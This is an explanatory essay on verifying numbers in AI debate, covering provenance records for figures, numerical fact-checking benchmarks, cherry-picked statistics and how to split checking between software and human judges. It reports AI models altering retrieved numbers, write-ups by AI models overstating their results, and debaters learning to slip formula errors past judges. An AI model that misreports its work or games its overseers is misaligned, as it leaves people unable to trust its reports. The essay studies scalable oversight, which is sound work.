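The illness rate is a premise in any formal proof. If a debater assumes a rate of 10%, it follows that 53% of the people with positive tests are ill, but Lean cannot check how many people actually have the disease.

Solatorio's protocol, Proof-Carrying Numbers, can help check inputs by comparing displayed numbers with a trusted database. Each record gives the measure, who or what it describes, the date, the value, the unit and details such as the data version. Any number that the AI model doesn't link to a record appears unmarked, so the reader knows nobody has checked it. The comparison matters because models can alter numbers they have just retrieved. Solatorio cites a study in which a model received a deliberately altered drug dose and sometimes changed it to another value, much as the Lean translators did with altered proofs.

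In the medical example, the database could contain a correct record of the clinic's 10% rate, so the debater's number would match it and be marked "verified". The error would show up only in the record's description of the population, "patients at the clinic". So the judge should see the whole record beside the question. If the developer had also specified the population in the question, software could compare the two and flag the difference.

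Data publishers could set their own matching rules, such as exact agreement for drug doses and one decimal place for economic growth. Strict rules can cause false alarms. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database listed the Philippines' growth as 5.69201612823412%, the model wrote 5.69%, and a rule requiring an exact match produced a warning.

The protocol covers only numbers that appear in the database, although Solatorio suggests extending it to ratios and totals. Most numbers in a quantitative debate are calculated, so they need a record of the calculation as well as a source. For the 891 false positives, the record would show the 100 people who are ill being subtracted from the group of 10,000, and the remaining 9,900 being multiplied by the published 9% false positive rate. An opponent could then object to one step, such as the choice of rate. Each step also has to include what the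 number measured, to expose misattributed numbers like those that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in AI-written papers.

Even a complete history doesn't show that the original data are true. Solatorio acknowledges that data providers may be reluctant to take part if they fear liability for numbers that carry their name.

### Checking numbers against outside evidence

Often no database contains the number, so a checker has to search for evidence. CheckThat!, an annual research competition, tests systems that do this. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes a task in which each system received a claim and up to 100 retrieved passages, and had to label the claim true, false or conflicting. For the claim that 10% of people have the disease, the passages might include the clinic's study and a national survey that found 1%. "Conflicting" would then be a reasonable label, but the judge would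 still have to decide which source fits the question.

Better searches for evidence may help. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (Venktesh, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) broke claims into parts and collected evidence for each, roughly as human fact-checkers do. For the clinic's rate, one part would concern the disease and another the population. *TSVer* (2025) collected 304 claims from 41 fact-checking organisations, leaving out those that a simple lookup or a little arithmetic could settle. The remaining claims required reasoning about how figures changed over time, sometimes across several countries.

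Automated checking of numbers is not yet reliable enough to replace a judge. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) reports that numerical claims are still harder for language models to verify than other claims. The automatic checker in the small *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* experiment was wrong about most of the misleading claims.

A claim such as "unemployment is falling" is also hard to check because it doesn't specify a starting date and statisticians revise the official figures. *SoK* finds no accepted formal way to express which period such a claim covers or which revision of the data to check it against.

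### Accurate numbers that mislead

Suppose unemployment was 4% in 2023, 6% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. One debater can correctly report that it has risen since 2023, and the other that it has fallen since 2024. A checker that examines numbers one at a time would approve both arguments, because each number has a genuine source and each subtraction is right.

Selection can also create evidence where none exists. If researchers test a useless drug in 20 independent groups of patients, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance that at least one group shows a significant effect is

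1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A debater could cite that one group with correct arithmetic, an appropriate formula and a link to the data, and still mislead by omitting the other 19.

An opponent with the same data can supply the missing results, which is an advantage of debate over checking by software alone. The rules have to let the opponent challenge the overall conclusion as well as individual claims, as Barnes and Christiano's revised rules did. The opponent can't reply if the other side ran the 20 tests privately and disclosed only one, so the developer would need to record every analysis a debater runs and share the record with the opponent.

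*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated their results. A report can overstate results without any false numbers by giving the best of many runs and leaving out the rest. A full record of the runs would let an opponent or a program compare the report with everything the model tried.

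### Dividing the work between machines and debaters

Software is good at repeating calculations and comparing values, while an opponent can object to a choice. A debate could use both:

1. Before the debate, the developer writes down the quantity that the question asks for and the population it concerns.
2. Each debater submits an answer with its calculations, sources and a one-line description of every number.
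3. Software repeats the calculations, compares the inputs with their sources and returns anything that fails.
4. The opponent may then dispute a formula, an input or an omission, and must name which.
5. The judge decides that dispute.

The calculation 90/100 would pass the third step. In the fourth, the opponent would dispute the formula by pointing out that it gives 90% even when nobody is ill. If the answer were 53%, the opponent would dispute the input by showing the judge that the 10% describes patients at a clinic.

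None of the main debate experiments, with human or model judges, tested this division of work. The closest precedents are Khan and colleagues' quotation checker and the mathematical disputes that experts settled for Marro and colleagues. So there is no direct evidence on whether non-experts could settle the disputes that would remain.

There are reasons to think they could. The judge would not have to find the error, and finding it was much of the difficulty for the students with the faulty calculator. In many disputes, the judge would only have to answer a question in plain language, such as which people a percentage describes. Counts of people helped the clinic director who had struggled with percentages. Alcock and Weber's students and the jurors who saw a visual demonstration of a study's flaws also did better once someone pointed them to the problem.

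The case against using software is that it would remove the disputes that laypeople handle best. Anyone with a calculator can settle a disagreement about 9% of 9,900, but it may take training to understand a dispute about whether a forecast should treat two risks as independent. An extreme case can also refute one formula without showing which formula is right. Even among professional mathematicians who had accepted a doubtful proof, most still accepted it after reading other mathematicians' objection.

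Debaters would also adapt to what judges miss. Suppose judges catch 80% of arithmetic slips and 40% of formula errors. If debaters make equal numbers of both, software that catches every slip raises the share of errors caught from 60% to 70%. But a debater trained against these judges would learn to make formula errors whether or not the judges had the software, and the judges would still catch 40% of them. The software would help against that debater only if judges used the time it saved to check formulas more carefully, or if the required descriptions made formula errors easier to see.

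Laypeople may do well when the dispute is about which people or dates a number describes, and poorly when it is about the choice of a statistical model. A developer could send disputes about statistical models to a statistician, who would have to read only the disputed point. Someone would still have to sort the disputes, and a debater with a weak formula would have a reason to make the disagreement look simple enough for a layperson to judge.
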